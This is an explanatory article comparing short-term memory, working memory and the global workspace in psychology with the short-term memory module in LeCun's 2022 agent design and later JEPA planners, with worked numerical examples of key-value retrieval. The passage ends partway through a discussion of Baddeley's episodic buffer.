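# Short-term memory modules in AI agents and the difference between working memory and the global workspace

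## What short-term memory, working memory and the global workspace mean

Cognitive scientists use the terms short-term memory, working memory and global workspace to describe how a mind handles the small amount of information it is dealing with at any moment. The first two come from experimental psychology. The third comes from early artificial intelligence, and since the 1980s has been the basis of one of the main scientific theories of consciousness. Designers of AI systems use all three terms, but not always with the meanings that psychologists give them.

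In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun published a design for an autonomous agent, a machine that predicts what its actions will lead to and plans accordingly. The design includes a short-term memory module, which stores states of the world and their costs. Readers who know theories of consciousness may wonder whether this central store, which other parts of the system rely on, is the global workspace. The module's name doesn't settle the question, because psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about how short-term memory, working memory and the global workspace relate to each other in humans, and they use the terms inconsistently. This section therefore begins with what each one does.

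### Holding and manipulating

Short-term memory means holding information for seconds. *Working Memory Predicts Long‐Term Recognition of Auditory Sequences* (2025) gives the example of remembering a number just long enough to write it down. The term doesn't imply that the person manipulates the information or that the rest of the mind has access to it.

Unless the person rehearses the number by repeating it silently, it lasts roughly 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025). George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at seven chunks, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later revised this to four, give or take one. A chunk is whatever the person treats as a single item, so a familiar area code counts as one chunk rather than three.

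Norris (2017), in *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different*, argues that holding a number in mind takes more than activating long-term memories of its digits, contrary to the kind of view Cowan and others have defended. In the sequence 1, 3, 1, for example, activating what long-term memory contains about "1" and "3" records neither the order of the digits nor the fact that there are two ones. An extra mechanism has to record these, and it has the properties that psychologists normally attribute to a separate short-term store.

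Norris also points to patients who can hold only about two to four verbal items in short-term memory but whose long-term memory is relatively intact, and to others with the opposite problem. Critics reply that the second group also does badly on some short-term tasks. Norris answers that this happens only when the material exceeds short-term capacity, when healthy people also rely on long-term memory. The argument from repeated digits seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on how cleanly brain damage separates the two systems.

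Now suppose the person is abroad and the number is in domestic format. They have to drop the leading zero and add a country code in their head. That takes working memory, a limited-capacity system that holds and manipulates information for a current task. Norris finds that manipulation is the feature most accounts share, and repeats an older description of working memory as a "mental workspace". This phrase can mislead readers who come from consciousness research. It means a place where a person can work on the number, regardless of how many other processes receive the result.

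In *Opening Questions in Visual Working Memory*, Nobre traces the term "working memory" to George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who probably introduced it in 1960 for a quick-access memory that people use to carry out plans. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin applied it to their short-term store in 1968. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch used it for a model with several components, which has shaped the field ever since. Some researchers now reserve the term for that model. Others use it more widely but insist that it implies manipulation, conscious access, or both. Nobre requires only that visual contents be stored temporarily to guide behaviour. By that definition, remembering a phone number without altering it would also count as working memory, if the person had read the number off a page.

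Including consciousness in the definition of working memory settles by stipulation how working memory relates to the global workspace. In *Working Memory and Consciousness*, Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018) leave consciousness out. They define working memory as the storage system that maintains information in the service of ongoing work, and treat its link with consciousness as a question for experiments.

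Even this covers only the human case. In 2000 Baddeley separated three uses of "working memory" and warned that they are not interchangeable:

- In the study of human cognition, it means a limited-capacity system for the temporary storage and manipulation of information in tasks such as comprehension, learning and reasoning.
- In animal learning laboratories, it means storage across several trials on the same day. A rat in a radial arm maze, which has to remember which arms it has already visited, is the standard example. Baddeley thought that the rat probably relies on long-term memory.
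- In AI, it means a component of production systems, which are programs built from if-then rules called productions. Baddeley described this component as the place that holds the productions, and noted that its capacity is often unlimited.

The AI description is a little loose, since in most production systems the working memory holds the facts that the rules test, and the rules are stored separately. The point about capacity is still correct, because a capacity limit is central to what psychologists mean by working memory, while an engineer can use the same name for a store without one.

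AI designs can use these terms even more loosely. IDA, a software agent that assigns sailors to new tours of duty, has a module called "working memory". Baars and Franklin (2003), in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, warn against confusing this module with working memory in the psychological sense. The module models only the buffers that hold sights and sounds before anything becomes conscious, and other parts of IDA do the rest of what psychologists would call working memory.

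### Making a content available to everything

The global workspace is a limited-capacity hub that makes its current contents available to many specialised processes at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars built a theory of consciousness around it. In the version by Baars and Franklin, the brain is a collection of specialised networks that work unconsciously, and the workspace is a fleeting memory whose focal contents reach many of them. The theory associates the workspace's contents with what the person is conscious of, and the usual test is whether the person can report it accurately.

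When the phone number is in the workspace, the processes that control speech, hand movements and long-term memory can all use it, so the person can say the number, write it down or memorize it. A process that deals with dates might also recognize the last four digits as the year a friend was born, even though the person wasn't looking for a year.

A person can keep the number in memory without keeping it in the workspace. Someone who opens a drawer full of old batteries may think about batteries for a moment and then recall the number. In *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, Baars (1997) points out that people can say a word silently, let it fade, and still recall it for about ten seconds. He infers that an unconscious memory of the word survives in the meantime. The evidence is introspective, and a sceptic could say that the word never quite left awareness. But if Baars is right, holding something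 in memory is different from having it in the workspace, and the same digits can move in and out of the workspace within a few seconds.

### Broadcast and retrieval by query

A process can get stored content through retrieval by query or through broadcast. In retrieval by query, the process sends a request and the store returns the matching content only to that process, much like looking up a number in a contact list. Broadcast makes one item available to all receiving processes, whether or not they requested it, much like reading the number aloud to a full room.

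The two are easy to confuse because either can in principle give a process access to anything in the store. Baars compares the reach of consciousness with the Macintosh search command, which can find any document by its name or content, but adds that consciousness involves more than this. One difference is who receives the result. The search command returns a document to the user who typed the request, whereas in Baars's main metaphor, a theatre, an actor's words reach the whole audience and each listener interprets them differently.

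A query also requires a process that can specify, at least roughly, what information it needs. The process that deals with dates would have had no reason to request a phone number, so in a system with only queries the coincidence with the birth year would probably go unnoticed. Broadcast avoids this problem by sending content to processes that haven't requested it. But if every receiver gets the same content, the system can send out only one item at a time, or very few, whereas a store that answers queries can be enormous and can serve different processes with different contents. Baars uses a similar trade-off to answer what the 1997 article presents as the central puzzle about consciousness, which is why it is so narrow when the brain's unconscious processes are so numerous and work in parallel. His answer is that the narrow channel is useful because it reaches nearly all of them.

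A store that every module in a system can query does not broadcast if each answer goes only to the module that asked. This case is easy to misjudge because the store is shared, and a diagram will show it in the middle with arrows to every module.

The idea of a workspace shared by many specialists is older than global workspace theory and goes back to the blackboard systems of early AI. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) identifies the first of these as Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that evolved between 1971 and 1976. A blackboard system has specialised programs called knowledge sources, a central data structure called the blackboard, and a control strategy that activates the knowledge sources. *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*, a NASA record, quotes Nii's picture of a group of agents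 standing around a blackboard, reading what is on it, thinking about the state of the solution and writing up their conclusions as they reach them.

Suppose a program of this kind is processing a recording of the phone number, and one digit in the area code could be a five or a nine. A knowledge source that analyzes sounds writes both candidates on the board. Another, which stores the existing area codes, crosses out the nine. Together they identify a digit that neither could identify alone, without either needing any information about the other.

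Baars credits research groups led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with first developing the global workspace architecture. The groups wanted programs that could solve hard problems, and they did not connect the architecture with consciousness. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) defines a global workspace as a hub of "binding and propagation" among loosely coupled elements, a definition that fits software as well as brains. The paper describes its use in computing as recruiting specialised agents to resolve an ambiguity.

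In both a blackboard and Baars's workspace, what one specialist contributes is available to others it has no direct connection with. But a blackboard can hold an entire half-finished solution and keep it for a long time, while the contents of the workspace are fleeting and compete for very little room.

### How the workspace could relate to working memory

The literature contains four answers to how the global workspace and working memory are related. Each implies something different about the phone number.

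- The workspace is working memory. *The role of consciousness in the phonological loop* (2013) shows how a definition can lead here: if an item is in working memory only when a person can report it, then working memory contains only consciously accessible information. William James's "primary memory", a forerunner of the concept, was more or less the contents of consciousness. A lot hangs on "accessible". During the moment with the batteries, the number is out of mind, but the person could still report it on request.
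- The workspace is one part of working memory. Persuh and colleagues read Baddeley this way, with the episodic buffer, a store that binds information from several sources, in the role of the workspace. This leaves room for the digits to sit in some other part of working memory while the workspace holds something else.
- The workspace is a separate process that working memory tasks use. Baars and Franklin argue that conscious broadcasts recruit the unconscious networks that do the detailed work of rehearsing a number or inspecting a mental image. The number would then pass through the workspace each time the person rehearses it, and something else would store it in between.
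- Conscious contents do not depend on working memory. Persuh and colleagues note that several theories of consciousness make no assumptions about working memory. Integrated information theory, for instance, makes a mental state conscious if it integrates enough information, and higher-order theories make it conscious if the person is suitably aware of being in it. The digits could then be in working memory unconsciously, and a person could in principle be conscious of things that never got into working memory.

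Working memory and the global workspace are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Baars's 1997 theatre metaphor treats working memory as the stage and consciousness as a bright spot on it, which makes the workspace look like part of working memory. His 2003 article with Franklin presents the workspace more as a service that working memory tasks use. Part of the disagreement is surely about what counts as working memory, and part is about what the brain does.

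Since the names are so unreliable, it is safer to compare human and machine stores by putting the same questions to each:

- What does it store? It could hold the digits themselves or pointers to digits that are somewhere else. Norris thinks that human short-term memory must use pointers at some level, and that these work best inside a store for one kind of material, such as speech sounds.
- For how long? An unrehearsed phone number lasts seconds, but Persuh and colleagues put no limit on duration in their definition of working memory.
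- How much? Baars gives seven items when people can rehearse and about four when they can't. There is also a dispute about what to count. Some psychologists think that visual working memory has a fixed number of slots, and others that it has a resource which people can spread over any number of items, with less precision for each.
- What decides entry? Attention, a competition between contents, or an explicit instruction to save something could all do it. Some neuroscientists also take a sudden, self-sustaining rise in brain activity, called ignition, to mark entry into the workspace.
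- Who can read it? The answer might be one particular process, any process that sends a query, or every process without asking.
- Can the system manipulate a content where it is stored? In Baddeley's model the central executive directs attention and has no storage of its own, so it has to work on what other components hold. A machine might instead copy the phone number out, change it somewhere else and write the new version back, and from the outside the result would look the same.

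## The short-term memory module in LeCun's agent architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent made of six modules. LeCun posted this position paper on OpenReview and presents it as a way of combining ideas that mostly existed already. He reports no experiments with a complete agent. He specifies the short-term memory module only in a few paragraphs, captions and equations, which don't always agree.

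The six modules are:

- The perception module turns sensor signals into an estimate of the current world state, which is the vector or set of vectors in which the agent represents its situation.
- The world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts the world states that a proposed series of actions would lead to.
- The cost module gives a world state a number for how bad it is, called its energy, by adding the output of a fixed function, the intrinsic cost, to that of a trainable function, the critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs.
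- The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the agent's motors.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.
- The short-term memory module stores world states and their costs, and returns them to modules that need them.

LeCun wants all the modules to be differentiable, which lets the agent calculate how a small change in one module's output would change the final cost, and use the result to improve a plan or train a module. This limits what kind of memory will work. If a lookup always returned one exact record, a small change in the request would usually have no effect, but at some point it would abruptly switch the result to a different record. The lookup LeCun suggests avoids this by blending several records.

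### What the module stores and which modules use it

The module stores relevant information about past, current and future world states, along with the intrinsic cost of each state. The world model predicts the future states. LeCun doesn't define "relevant".

LeCun describes the stored cost in different ways. When the agent reacts without planning, the cost module stores the total energy, which includes the critic's prediction. When the agent plans, the memory receives costs from both the intrinsic cost and the critic. In the passage on training the critic, each record is a triplet of a time, a state and an intrinsic energy. The triplet is the most precise version and fits the purpose best, because the critic has to learn to predict the intrinsic energy, which must therefore be stored as a separate number.

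At least two modules write to the short-term memory. The cost module, or its intrinsic part, adds the records that contain costs. The world model stores new state values when it predicts the future or reconstructs the past, and when it fills gaps or corrects inconsistencies in its estimate of the present.

The world model also reads from the store by sending queries and receiving values. The critic queries it for past states and costs during training, and the policy module, a part of the actor that picks actions without planning, can do the same. The configurator takes input from every other module, so it presumably gets something from the memory too, but LeCun doesn't specify what.

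LeCun also says that the module plays some of the same roles as the hippocampus in vertebrates, but he doesn't say which ones. The comparison fits poorly with the module's name, since damage to the hippocampus typically impairs long-term memory and leaves short-term memory mostly intact. It suggests a store of episodes more than a place to hold information briefly, such as a phone number. LeCun puts the world model somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, a region that many neuroscientists associate with working memory.

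### Reacting and planning

The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun calls Mode-1 and Mode-2 after psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2".

Mode-1 is reactive. Suppose the agent is a legged robot whose intrinsic cost is low when it stands and high when it falls. As it crosses a flat floor, the perception module computes the current state, s₀. The policy module turns s₀ directly into an action, a₀ = A(s₀), and the actor sends it to the legs. The cost module computes the energy of s₀ and stores the two as a pair.

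The policy module may also consult the memory before it acts. It can retrieve earlier world states, which would help if the robot has just walked past a chair that its camera no longer shows. LeCun suggests that it could also retrieve an action associated with the current state. The records would then have to include actions, and he notes elsewhere that a state vector may contain information about actions the agent took or imagined. Mode-1 doesn't need the world model, but the agent can use the model to predict one step ahead, then improve it by comparing the prediction with what happens.

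When the robot reaches a staircase, it may need Mode-2, which involves planning:

1. The perception module computes s₀, and the cost module computes and stores its cost.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after the first action, uses that to predict the state after the second, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. The cost module computes the energy of each predicted state and adds these up.
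5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, which can mean repeating the previous steps many times.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the legs. The agent then observes the result and starts again.
7. After every action, the states and their costs go into the short-term memory module.

Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns both the world model and part of the cost.

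In this list, the memory receives records at the start and the end, and none of the seven steps requires reading from it. But LeCun also writes that the world model accesses and updates the memory while predicting, so steps 3 to 5 probably involve many reads and writes that the list omits.

### Training the critic

The clearest use of the memory is in training the critic. Planning takes a lot of computation, and a robot that could simulate only the next second would not predict that leaning too far over a stair leads to a fall if the fall came after that second. The critic is meant to solve this by giving the leaning state a high cost immediately.

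To learn this, the critic retrieves a past state, sₜ, and the intrinsic energy of a state some steps later, sₜ₊ₙ. It then adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error

(IC(sₜ₊ₙ) − TC(sₜ))²

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC, for "trainable cost", is the critic's output. Say that the robot was leaning at time 10 and lying on the floor at time 12, with an intrinsic energy of 5. If the critic's output for the leaning state is 1, the squared error is 16. Training raises the output towards 5, and after enough such cases the actor can avoid leaning without having to simulate the fall.

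LeCun calls this a simple scenario. The critic could also learn to predict a sum of future energies that gives less weight to later ones, or a distribution of possible energies. He compares the general approach to A2C, a standard method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards and penalties.

Training the critic this way requires records to last for some minimum time, which LeCun never specifies. The state at time 10 has to stay in the store until the energy at time 12 is available. For the critic to learn about consequences that come ten minutes after the robot's actions, records have to last at least ten minutes, much longer than a person remembers a phone number without rehearsing it.

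### Perceived and imagined states in one store

In LeCun's architecture, the short-term memory stores records from both perception and the world model's imagination during planning. A robot that plans well rarely falls, so it collects few real examples of falling, but its critic still needs to learn about falls. The critic can learn from imagined ones because the intrinsic cost can score a predicted state just as it scores a perceived one.

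A triplet doesn't indicate whether its state is predicted or actual. Suppose that at time 10 the robot predicts that it will be standing on the top stair at time 12, with an energy of 0. It then falls, and the actual energy at time 12 is 5. The memory may now contain two records for time 12. If a query for the energy at that time matches both equally well, it returns their average, 2.5, and the critic learns to predict half the actual energy that results from leaning.

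If the time in a triplet is in the future, the record must be imagined, but once that time has passed, it looks like any other record. A designer could add a label to the state vector to mark whether a record is imagined or real. This would fit LeCun's design, since he allows the vector to contain information about planned and executed actions, though he doesn't propose such a label. He may have considered it an implementation detail, but unless the world model is very accurate, it's hard to see how the critic could be trained reliably without some way to tell imagined records from real ones.

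### Retrieval, with numbers

LeCun suggests building the module as a key-value memory. Each entry has a key, which is a vector representing what the entry is about, and a value, which is the content to be retrieved. A module reads from the memory by sending a query vector. The memory compares the query with every key, turns the match scores into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values.

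Suppose the memory has three entries and the query gets match scores of 2, 1 and 0. A common way to turn these into weights is the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the stored values are energies of 4, 1 and 0, the memory returns

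0.67 × 4 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 ≈ 2.9

The value 2.9, which is not stored in any entry, is an estimate of the energy of a state that resembles the first entry most and the others somewhat. Such blending is sensible for energies, and LeCun counts the ability to interpolate as an advantage. He adds that this kind of memory can learn from one example, because a single new entry can change later answers. Blending whole world states is riskier, since an average of "the bottle is in the kitchen" and "the bottle is in the dining room" may not describe any possible situation.

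A memory that uses softmax can't indicate that nothing matched, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. If the scores were −3, −4 and −5, all three entries would be poor matches, but the weights would be the same as before and the memory would again return 2.9.

In a later passage LeCun gives a version that deals with this. It adds a positive constant, γ, to the total before dividing:

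weight of entry j = exp(scoreⱼ) / (γ + sum of all exp(score))

With γ = 1, the good matches return about 2.7, close to the earlier answer. The poor matches return only about 0.2, because their weights now add up to 0.07. LeCun suggests using γ as a threshold for whether a query matches anything well enough. If the stored values are energies, a designer would have to check the weights as well as the answer, since an answer near zero could mean that the situation is harmless or that the memory contains nothing like it.

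LeCun says in this passage that the match function measures the dissimilarity between key and query. But his formula gives the largest weights to the largest scores, so with a dissimilarity score the least similar entry would contribute most to the answer. This must be a slip or a missing minus sign.

### Updating only what an event changes

The version with γ comes from a section on tracking the state of the world. Deep learning systems usually represent a state as one large vector or array and recompute it at each step. LeCun considers this wasteful, since most actions change very little. When someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the bottle and the two rooms change.

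He therefore proposes a writable world-state memory with roughly one entry per object or place. The bottle's entry might say that it is in the kitchen, and the kitchen's entry that it contains the bottle. After each event the world model outputs a set of queries with new values. The memory uses each query to find the matching entries, and then updates them by the rule

new value = c × r + (1 − c) × old value

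where r is the value to be written and c is the entry's weight. An entry with a weight of 1 takes on the new value completely, and one with a weight of 0 doesn't change. If the query is far from every existing key, the memory creates a new entry with the query as its key.

The write is more selective when the keys differ more sharply. With the weights from the earlier example, writing the value 10 into entries that hold 4, 1 and 0 changes them to about 8.0, 3.2 and 0.9. The write was aimed at the first entry, but it also more than tripled the second. If the match scores had been 10, 0 and 0, the first entry would have become almost exactly 10 and the others would have barely changed. The rule therefore leaves the other entries nearly unchanged only if the agent has learned keys that clearly distinguish the bottle from, say, the glass next to it.

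LeCun doesn't say whether the world-state memory is the short-term memory module or a separate component. They are probably the same, because both are key-value memories that the world model reads and updates as it predicts. But the critic needs a log of old states to compare with later energies, while a world-state memory overwrites old information, such as a bottle's previous location after the bottle moves. A single module could do both by saving a copy of the world state at regular intervals, but LeCun doesn't describe this.

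### What LeCun leaves unspecified

Several properties that psychologists would want to know about a short-term store are missing from the paper:

- Capacity. LeCun sets no limit on the number of entries. The bottleneck he does describe is in the world model: the agent has only one, so it can work on only one complex task at a time, while several policy modules can run at once.
- Decay. Records have no stated lifetime, despite the module's name. The only way he describes for content to disappear is for a new value to overwrite it.
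- Competition for entry. The actor may consider thousands of action sequences before it chooses one. LeCun says that predicted states go into the memory, but not whether this includes the states from rejected plans, or whether anything filters them.
- The configurator's control over reading. In one place he lists the modules that the configurator sets up as perception, the world model, the cost and the actor, which leaves out the memory. In another he writes that it modulates the parameters and connections of all the other modules. Even on the narrower description it could influence reading indirectly, by changing what the world model asks for.

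Because of these gaps, two engineers could follow the paper faithfully and build quite different memory modules. LeCun wrote it as a position paper to set a research direction, so it would be unfair to fault it for leaving them.

### What later planners store

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Begeek's *World models* (2026) describes AMI and other companies as silent about their products, so the public evidence on what such planners store comes from research papers.

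Most of these planners use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's proposal for world models that predict a compact representation of the next observation rather than every pixel. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) summarizes how researchers have used these models. The planner searches for actions that minimize, over a finite horizon, the distance between the predicted representation and the goal's representation.

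*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this to robot arms with a model called V-JEPA 2-AC, and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller model for simulated tasks. LeCun co-authored both papers. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the robot version at Meta, LeCun's former employer. Papers from two other groups, *MemWM* (Sun and Zhu, 2026) and *LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026), added an explicit memory.

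| Planner | Source | What it can use from the past | How far ahead it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Assran and colleagues | The current frame and arm position; training clips lasted 16 frames, or four seconds | One action, in the paper's test of planning speed |
| LeWorldModel | Maes and colleagues | A short history of frames, three in the published examples | A short horizon, with a new plan after the first few actions |
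| RoboJEPA | Zholus and colleagues | Up to eight time steps | Depends on the task; training used chains of 2 and later 10 predictions |
| MemWM | Sun and Zhu | Three frames and ten learned memory slots | Five predictions, with a frame skip of five |
| LeMémoire | Pinon and colleagues | Three recent states with their actions, and a memory of earlier transitions | A finite horizon, like the planners it extends |

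The cost in these planners is much simpler than LeCun's. It is usually just the distance to a goal image, with no terms for pain or hunger and no critic that learns from stored energies, so memory no longer has a role in training the critic. V-JEPA 2-AC scores about 8,000 imagined futures before each action (800 candidates in each of ten rounds), but its design has no memory to store them.

RoboJEPA has something resembling a key-value memory. Its predictor uses attention, the standard mechanism in modern language models, which compares queries with keys and returns a weighted mix of values. To save computation, the planner keeps the keys and values of past steps in a rolling cache. The arithmetic is close to that of LeCun's module, but the cache stores entries only because they are recent, and the predictor cannot access entries more than eight steps old. Older information can survive only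 through its influence on entries still in the window.

A window this short would be a serious problem if the robot had to keep track of a long task, but the researchers mostly avoid this. To have V-JEPA 2-AC pick up an object and put it somewhere else, Assran and colleagues gave it three goal images in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. Because the images switched at fixed times, the planner didn't have to track its progress. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. They write that without the intermediate images, the task would require planning over a longer horizon, where prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

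Zholus and colleagues removed the intermediate images. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, completed the full pick-and-place task in 27% of trials and grasping alone in 67%. In simulation, they got much better results on longer tasks by training the model on chains of ten predictions instead of two. This helped it predict further ahead but didn't change its access to the past. *FF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses a separate model to predict intermediate goals. Its performance stayed stable as the distance to the goal grew, while planners that aimed straight at the goal image got worse. Researchers have therefore found ways to extend planning without a memory like LeCun's, though such a memory could still be useful.

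Dreamer, an older line of world models, handles the past differently. Sun and Zhu describe its models as recurrent, meaning they carry a state from one step to the next and update it with each observation. There is no fixed window, so in principle an event from the start of an episode can still affect the state at the end. But the state has a fixed size, and whatever the robot saw 50 steps ago remains only as a trace mixed with everything since, so the model can't look up that particular moment. Dreamer also uses imagined futures mainly to train a policy, which then acts without searching for a plan, so it is closer to Mode-1 than to Mode-2.

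MemWM uses nearly the same reading rule as LeCun's memory. The current state is the query, and softmax weights determine how much each of ten slots contributes. Sun and Zhu divide the scores by 0.5 before the softmax, which gives the best match more weight. In the earlier example, this would turn scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0 and move the answer from 2.9 to 3.6, closer to the best match. MemWM's average success rate over four simulated tasks was 89.9%, compared with 85.8% for LeWorldModel, which is the same design without the memory.

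However, the model learns the slots' contents during training and doesn't change them afterwards, so they don't record what has happened to the agent. They seem to hold general knowledge about the stages of a task. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, one slot is most active as the agent approaches the block and another as it starts to push. Increasing the number of slots to 20 lowered average success to 85.7%. MemWM is evidence that reading from memory by query can improve a planner, but it doesn't test the other half of LeCun's proposal, which is writing to memory.

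LeMémoire writes to its memory as it acts, and Pinon and colleagues explicitly connect it to LeCun's idea of a world model supported by a short-term memory. Their agent faces worlds with changes that no single image reveals, such as a slippery surface or commands that move the arm in a rotated direction. After each action, the agent stores the recent states and actions, the resulting state, and the difference between that state and what the original model would have predicted. Before the agent makes each plan, a small network condenses the whole memory into 16 numbers that describe how the current world behaves, and the predictor uses them.

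On PushT, with changes more extreme than any in training, the memory raised success from 50% to 72%. When Pinon and colleagues emptied it after every episode, success fell to 60%. Giving the agent a memory from the wrong world showed that the planner relies on what the memory contains. Where several changes were combined, this cut success from 53% to 20%, below the 32% that the same model achieved when trained without a memory.

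The same paper compares its method with AdaJEPA, another planner LeCun co-wrote, which keeps recent experience in the model's weights. AdaJEPA adjusts the weights slightly each time it replans and resets them after each episode. On the extreme PushT changes it reached 49%, slightly below the model without a memory. Pinon and colleagues ran this test and had a stake in the outcome, though they tried both the published settings for AdaJEPA and tuned ones.

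Unlike LeCun's module, LeMémoire stores no costs. It also stores only transitions that the agent has executed, so perceived and imagined states can't be mixed up. Its reader condenses the entire memory, whereas LeCun's world model would query particular entries. LeMémoire does offer a first answer to the question of capacity, at least for simple simulated worlds. On PushT, keeping only the last 50 transitions gave a success rate within 1.3 percentage points of keeping them all, and when the world changed every 25 episodes, an agent with a memory of that size readapted within about ten episodes.

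## Baddeley's working memory, from episodic buffer to awareness buffer

LeCun's design gives an agent one short-term store for all kinds of world states. Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model of human working memory has several components. In 2000 Baddeley added another, the episodic buffer, which is relevant to the global workspace because he took its contents to be conscious. If he was right, the workspace may be only one part of working memory.

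### The model of 1974

In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2025) recall that the work began with the question of what short-term memory is for. Several psychologists had claimed that it serves as a general working memory for thinking, but some of the little evidence available suggested otherwise. Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington had described a patient who could hold very few spoken items but had no obvious general problem with thinking.

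Baddeley and Hitch imitated the patient's condition in healthy people by giving them irrelevant material to remember while they reasoned, read prose or learned lists of words. All three tasks gave the same pattern. When the irrelevant material filled short-term memory to capacity, performance got moderately worse but didn't collapse, and when the load was well below capacity there was little or no effect. Short-term memory therefore seemed to be only a part of what people think with. The model they built on this has three components:

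- The phonological loop holds speech-based information, which fades quickly unless the person repeats it silently.
- The visuospatial sketchpad does a similar job for what things look like and where they are.
- The central executive directs attention and controls what happens to the information in the other two.

In Baddeley's model, someone converting a phone number to international format holds the digits in the phonological loop while the central executive controls the conversion. Shallice and Warrington's patient would have a damaged loop and an intact executive.

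The evidence for the loop comes largely from what makes lists hard to remember. Letters that sound alike, such as g, c, b and t, are harder than letters that don't, and long words are harder than short ones. Saying "the" over and over, a technique called articulatory suppression, makes recall worse and removes the disadvantage of long words, as expected if long words are hard because they take longer to rehearse. To test the sketchpad, Baddeley and his co-workers had people keep a stylus on a moving spot of light. This disrupted a memory task that relied on spatial imagery but did not disrupt a verbal version of the task.

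The original estimate was that unrehearsed traces in the loop decay in about two seconds, but later studies cast doubt on whether time itself causes the forgetting. Hitch and colleagues now regard this as unresolved, and still treat the loop as a small speech-based store that loses information rapidly, whatever the cause.

In the 1974 model, the central executive could store information as well as process it, but early experiments gave little support for the idea that storing more left it less capacity for processing. In 1986 Baddeley redefined the executive as purely attentional. He drew on a theory by Donald Norman and Shallice in which habits run automatically and a limited supervisory system intervenes when they conflict or the situation is new. This left the loop and the sketchpad as the only stores in the model.

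### Why two stores were not enough

By 2000 Baddeley had several findings that neither the loop nor the sketchpad could explain. One was that articulatory suppression has only a modest effect on memory for written digits. People normally turn these digits into speech to rehearse them. Suppression prevents this, so it should keep the digits out of the loop and severely impair recall, but in a typical study span falls only from about seven digits to five. Patients who can remember just one digit they hear can typically recall about four that they see. The sketchpad is unlikely to hold these digits because it is good at storing a single complex pattern but poor at keeping items in order.

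Sentences raised a similar problem. Most people start making mistakes when they repeat more than five or six unrelated words, but they can repeat a meaningful sentence of 16 words or more, presumably because knowledge of language lets them group the words into chunks. A patient known as PV had a span of one unrelated word but could repeat sentences of five words. If the chunks were stored in the loop, PV, whose loop held only one word, should have done no better with sentences. If they were stored in long-term memory, which was normal in PV, PV should have managed about 15 words. Baddeley concluded that a further store was the simplest explanation, though he couldn't rule out some complicated interaction between the loop and long-term memory.

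The third finding concerned people with severe amnesia. Clinicians often read patients a paragraph containing 15 to 20 ideas and ask them to recall it immediately and again after about 20 minutes. Severely amnesic patients do badly after the delay, but a few have near-normal immediate recall, provided that their intelligence or executive control is intact. The paragraph is far too long for the loop to hold, and these patients can't form a lasting memory of it. Endel Tulving told Baddeley that he had watched an amnesic patient keep track of the contract and the cards played in a game of bridge and win the rubber.

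Baddeley's first explanation was that hearing the paragraph temporarily activates knowledge already in long-term memory. He came to doubt that this was enough, and used the example of an elephant that plays ice hockey to explain why. Few people have any memory of such a thing, and activating what they know about elephants and about hockey doesn't tell them how the elephant would hold the stick. They have to combine the two and keep the result in mind while they work on it. They can then imagine the elephant in different positions. Baddeley thought it could deliver a formidable body check but might be even better in goal. This is what he meant by manipulation, and it requires a store that can hold a new combination while the person alters it.

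Baddeley conceded that all this could in principle happen in long-term memory, but he knew of no evidence that intelligent patients with very poor long-term memory have trouble building the representations they need to solve problems. This argument is weaker than the one from PV because it rests on an absence of evidence. The elephant example still shows what the new store was supposed to do.

### The episodic buffer

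Baddeley made four claims about the episodic buffer:

- It has a limited capacity, because giving simultaneous access to many different kinds of information is computationally demanding.
- It uses a common code, so that sights, sounds and meanings can be parts of one representation.
- It holds episodes, in which information is bound together across space and potentially across time. In this it resembles long-term memory for events, but it is temporary and can survive in people with severe amnesia.
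- The central executive retrieves its contents through conscious awareness.

Baddeley based the last claim on experiments with Jackie Andrade, in which people held an image in mind and rated its vividness while a second task occupied either the loop or the sketchpad. When they imagined shapes or tones they had just been given, vividness depended mainly on the corresponding store. When the image came from long-term memory, such as a familiar scene or the sound of a ringing telephone, the two stores mattered much less. The episodic buffer gave the model a place for detailed conscious images, which it had lacked.

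In this version, the executive reads from the buffer and controls what goes into it by attending to something in the outside world, in another part of working memory or in long-term memory. Baddeley also assumed that the executive does the binding, a claim he and his colleagues could test.

### Does binding need the executive?

If the executive has to join a colour to a shape, keeping it busy should hurt memory for the combination more than memory for the colour or the shape alone. Allen, Baddeley and Hitch (2006) tested this in *Is the binding of visual features in working memory resource-demanding?* by showing people sets of coloured shapes while they did a demanding verbal task. The demanding task in this research is usually counting backwards, and the control task is repeating a number, which uses the voice just as much but leaves the executive mostly free.

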